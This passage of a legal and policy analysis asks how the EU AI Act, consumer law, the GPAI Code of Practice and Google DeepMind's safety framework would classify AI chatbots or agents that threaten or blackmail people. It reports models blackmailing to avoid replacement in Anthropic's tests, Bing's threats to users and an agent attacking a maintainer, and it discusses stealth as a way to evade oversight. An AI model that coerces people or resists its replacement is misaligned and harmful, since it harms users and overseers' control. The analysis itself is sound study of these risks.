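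### Significant harm

Even if a threat counts as a manipulative technique, the harm may not be significant enough. A user who gives in to the budgeting app loses a modest monthly fee. The Commission says authorities can consider how many people a practice affects, but also that the effect on each person must be significant. A $10 loss for each of a million users would therefore probably not be enough.

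The harm must also come from the behaviour that the system distorted. If the user gives in, their spending stays private. If they refuse and the company tells their partner, the harm could be far worse than a lost fee, but it would come from the company's action, not from a decision that the threat distorted. Read literally, the article might therefore exclude the threat's most serious consequence.

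The user's distress might fill this gap. The guidelines recognise psychological harm that builds up over time and mention sexual extortion when explaining how AI can contribute to both psychological and physical harm. A user who kept paying for months out of fear would have a stronger case than one who paid once and forgot about it.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm but, as the Commission notes, not an impaired ability to make an informed decision. A sincere threat could therefore fit it more easily. The Commission accepts that heavy debt may count as a specific social or economic situation, so Article 5(1)(b) could apply if the budgeting app singled out indebted users for threats. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can be lonely, although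 exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

Neither ban requires that anyone intended the result. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training. A chatbot that learned to threaten people because threats kept them subscribed might be covered, unless the behaviour was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions.

#### The 2026 amendments

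Later changes to Article 5 don't settle the question. A regulation published in July 2026 added two bans, which have applied since 2 December (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Blackmailers sometimes use such images, but the bans are about producing them and don't mention threats.

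### Aggressive practices in consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 EU law, has two main categories of unfair practice, misleading and aggressive, and no separate category for manipulation. Misleading practices give consumers false information, present true information deceptively or leave out something important. Aggressive practices use harassment, coercion or undue influence.

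A practice is aggressive if it significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct, or is likely to, and so leads them to a decision about a product that they wouldn't otherwise make. A threat that the consumer understands perfectly can still meet this test, because the test is about freedom. *Undue influence* means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, even without physical force, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision.

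The directive's factors for judging whether a practice is aggressive also include threatening language, disproportionate obstacles to ending a contract, and threats to do something the business can't legally do. The budgeting app's threat probably involves all three. The company is using it to stop the user from cancelling, and telling someone's partner about their spending would normally break data protection law.

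Consumer law is also easier to apply than the AI Act because, as the European Commission notes, it has no threshold of significant harm, and authorities need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. If the user cancels despite the threat, Nozick would say that the company only attempted coercion, but it has probably still broken the law.

| Message from the budgeting app | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive |
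|---|---|---|
| Sincere threat to expose spending | Unclear whether the technique counts, and the harm may be too small | Aggressive |
| The same threat as a bluff | Deceptive technique, but the harm may be too small | Aggressive and probably misleading |
| Lie about the credit score | Deceptive technique, but the harm is probably too small | Misleading |
| Guilt trip about the team | Perhaps a manipulative technique, but the harm is probably too small | Aggressive only if it amounts to undue influence |
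| "I will be cold to you" | Perhaps a manipulative technique, but harmless to most users | Probably too weak to be aggressive |

The bluff falls under both of the directive's headings because a practice can be misleading and aggressive at once. A codebook could treat bluffs the same way by letting annotators choose several labels.

However, the directive covers only businesses' dealings with consumers, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that blackmailed an executive at the company it worked for. Criminal law covers blackmail by people, but if an agent made the threat without instructions, prosecutors might struggle to find a person who intended it.

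### "Harmful manipulation" in risk policies

Regulators and AI companies also use "harmful manipulation" to name a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists it as one of four risks that developers who sign the code must consider. The others are loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

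The code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The definition covers persuasion, deception and personalised targeting aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, but doesn't list threats. Blackmailing a central banker with secrets from their private messages might still count as personalised targeting, since the definition doesn't require the influence to be hidden. Threatening a few hundred subscribers of a budgeting app would not count, because the subscribers are neither a large population nor high-stakes decision-makers.

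*Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code mentions misalignment and resistance to changed goals as possible causes. Blackmail like that in Anthropic's tests, where models tried to prevent their own replacement, fits this category much better than it fits harmful manipulation. But if the budgeting company had told its chatbot to threaten customers, the case wouldn't fit, because the company would still control the chatbot.

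Developers also have to look for risks beyond the four, such as risks to privacy and fundamental rights. The code lists a model's "lawlessness" as a possible source of risk, which covers acting without reasonable regard for the legally protected interests of the people affected. Blackmail is an obvious example. But the code deals only with risks that are specific to highly capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market. A developer could reasonably decide that occasional threats to individual customers don't meet that standard.

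Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), the company's policy on severe risks, classifies harmful manipulation as misuse, meaning that people use a model's abilities to cause harm. A model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm is likely to result. The company describes this threshold as exploratory.

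The code refers to behaviour *or* beliefs, while Google DeepMind refers to beliefs *and* behaviour. Taken literally, the company's wording leaves out a criminal who uses a model to blackmail officials, because the officials may give in without changing their beliefs. This may not be deliberate, but it could affect what the company tests for. Google DeepMind (2026) mentions the threshold when presenting its manipulation study, whose eight cues don't include threats.

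The framework treats misalignment separately, and blackmail on a model's own initiative would belong in that category. The relevant threshold depends on whether a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. *Situational awareness* is the ability to discover and use relevant facts about its surroundings, and *stealth* is the ability to get around basic oversight. An agent that finds out about its supervisor's affair and threatens to reveal it shows some situational awareness, but an open threat isn't stealthy.

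Once a model reaches this threshold, Google DeepMind periodically assesses the risk from misalignment and may consider the model's tendencies and past incidents, so evidence of blackmail would be relevant. The framework doesn't require this assessment for models below the threshold, although Google has other safety practices for less severe risks.

The budgeting company's deliberate use of its chatbot to threaten customers is misuse, but it probably falls outside the whole framework because its scale is far too small to reach the manipulation threshold.

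### Risk registers and incident databases

PromptRiskDB is a risk register, a catalogue of things that could go wrong. Its entry *Manipulation and coercion* quotes a 2024 work on AI assistants by Gabriel and colleagues. The quoted passage is about people who trust and depend on a humanlike assistant so much that they feel compelled to agree with it, or leave their decisions to it entirely. It doesn't describe threats, despite the entry's title.

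PromptRiskDB files the entry under overreliance and marks the cause as intentional. The passage mentions people who might deliberately exploit a user's trust, but it also covers users losing autonomy when nobody intends to manipulate them. "Coercion" therefore seems to mean something close to undue influence here, so counting entries with that word in the title would be a poor way to measure how often registers include threats. The entry is still relevant to the companion chatbot, whose threat to turn cold would be effective because the user depends on it.

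Incident databases start from events instead of categories. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near-harm involving AI systems, and has an entry on the Bing chatbot's threats to users in 2023. Such a database can record a threat without anyone deciding whether it was manipulation. But it can't show how common threats are, because most people who receive one won't report it and the total number of conversations is unknown.

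Databases that record only harm could also miss threats that fail. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* has a useful category, the "near miss", for situations that could have become serious incidents but didn't. Blackmail that the victim ignored might qualify if giving in would have had serious consequences.

### Gaps and differences in naming

Some of these disagreements are only about names. Consumer law calls the budgeting app's threat aggressive, not manipulative, but this makes little practical difference because the threat is illegal under either label. It also matters little whether a developer assesses blackmail to prevent a shutdown under manipulation or loss of control, as long as someone assesses it.

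Other cases are real gaps that a new name wouldn't close. Suppose the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh had threatened to publish its post unless he accepted its code. Consumer law wouldn't apply, because he wasn't a customer. The AI Act's duties for users of AI systems don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission says criminal activity can't count as purely personal, so the exemption might depend on whether the threat was a crime. Providers remain responsible for their systems, but this agent's operator had switched between models from several companies. Harm to one volunteer would also be far too limited for the risk policies to cover.

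The AI Act protects people in any setting, so it matters most where consumer law doesn't apply. Suppose an employer's scheduling agent truthfully tells a worker that it will cut their shifts unless they withdraw a complaint. Employment law may well protect the worker, but the AI Act's ban on manipulation would be as hard to apply here as to the budgeting app's sincere threat.
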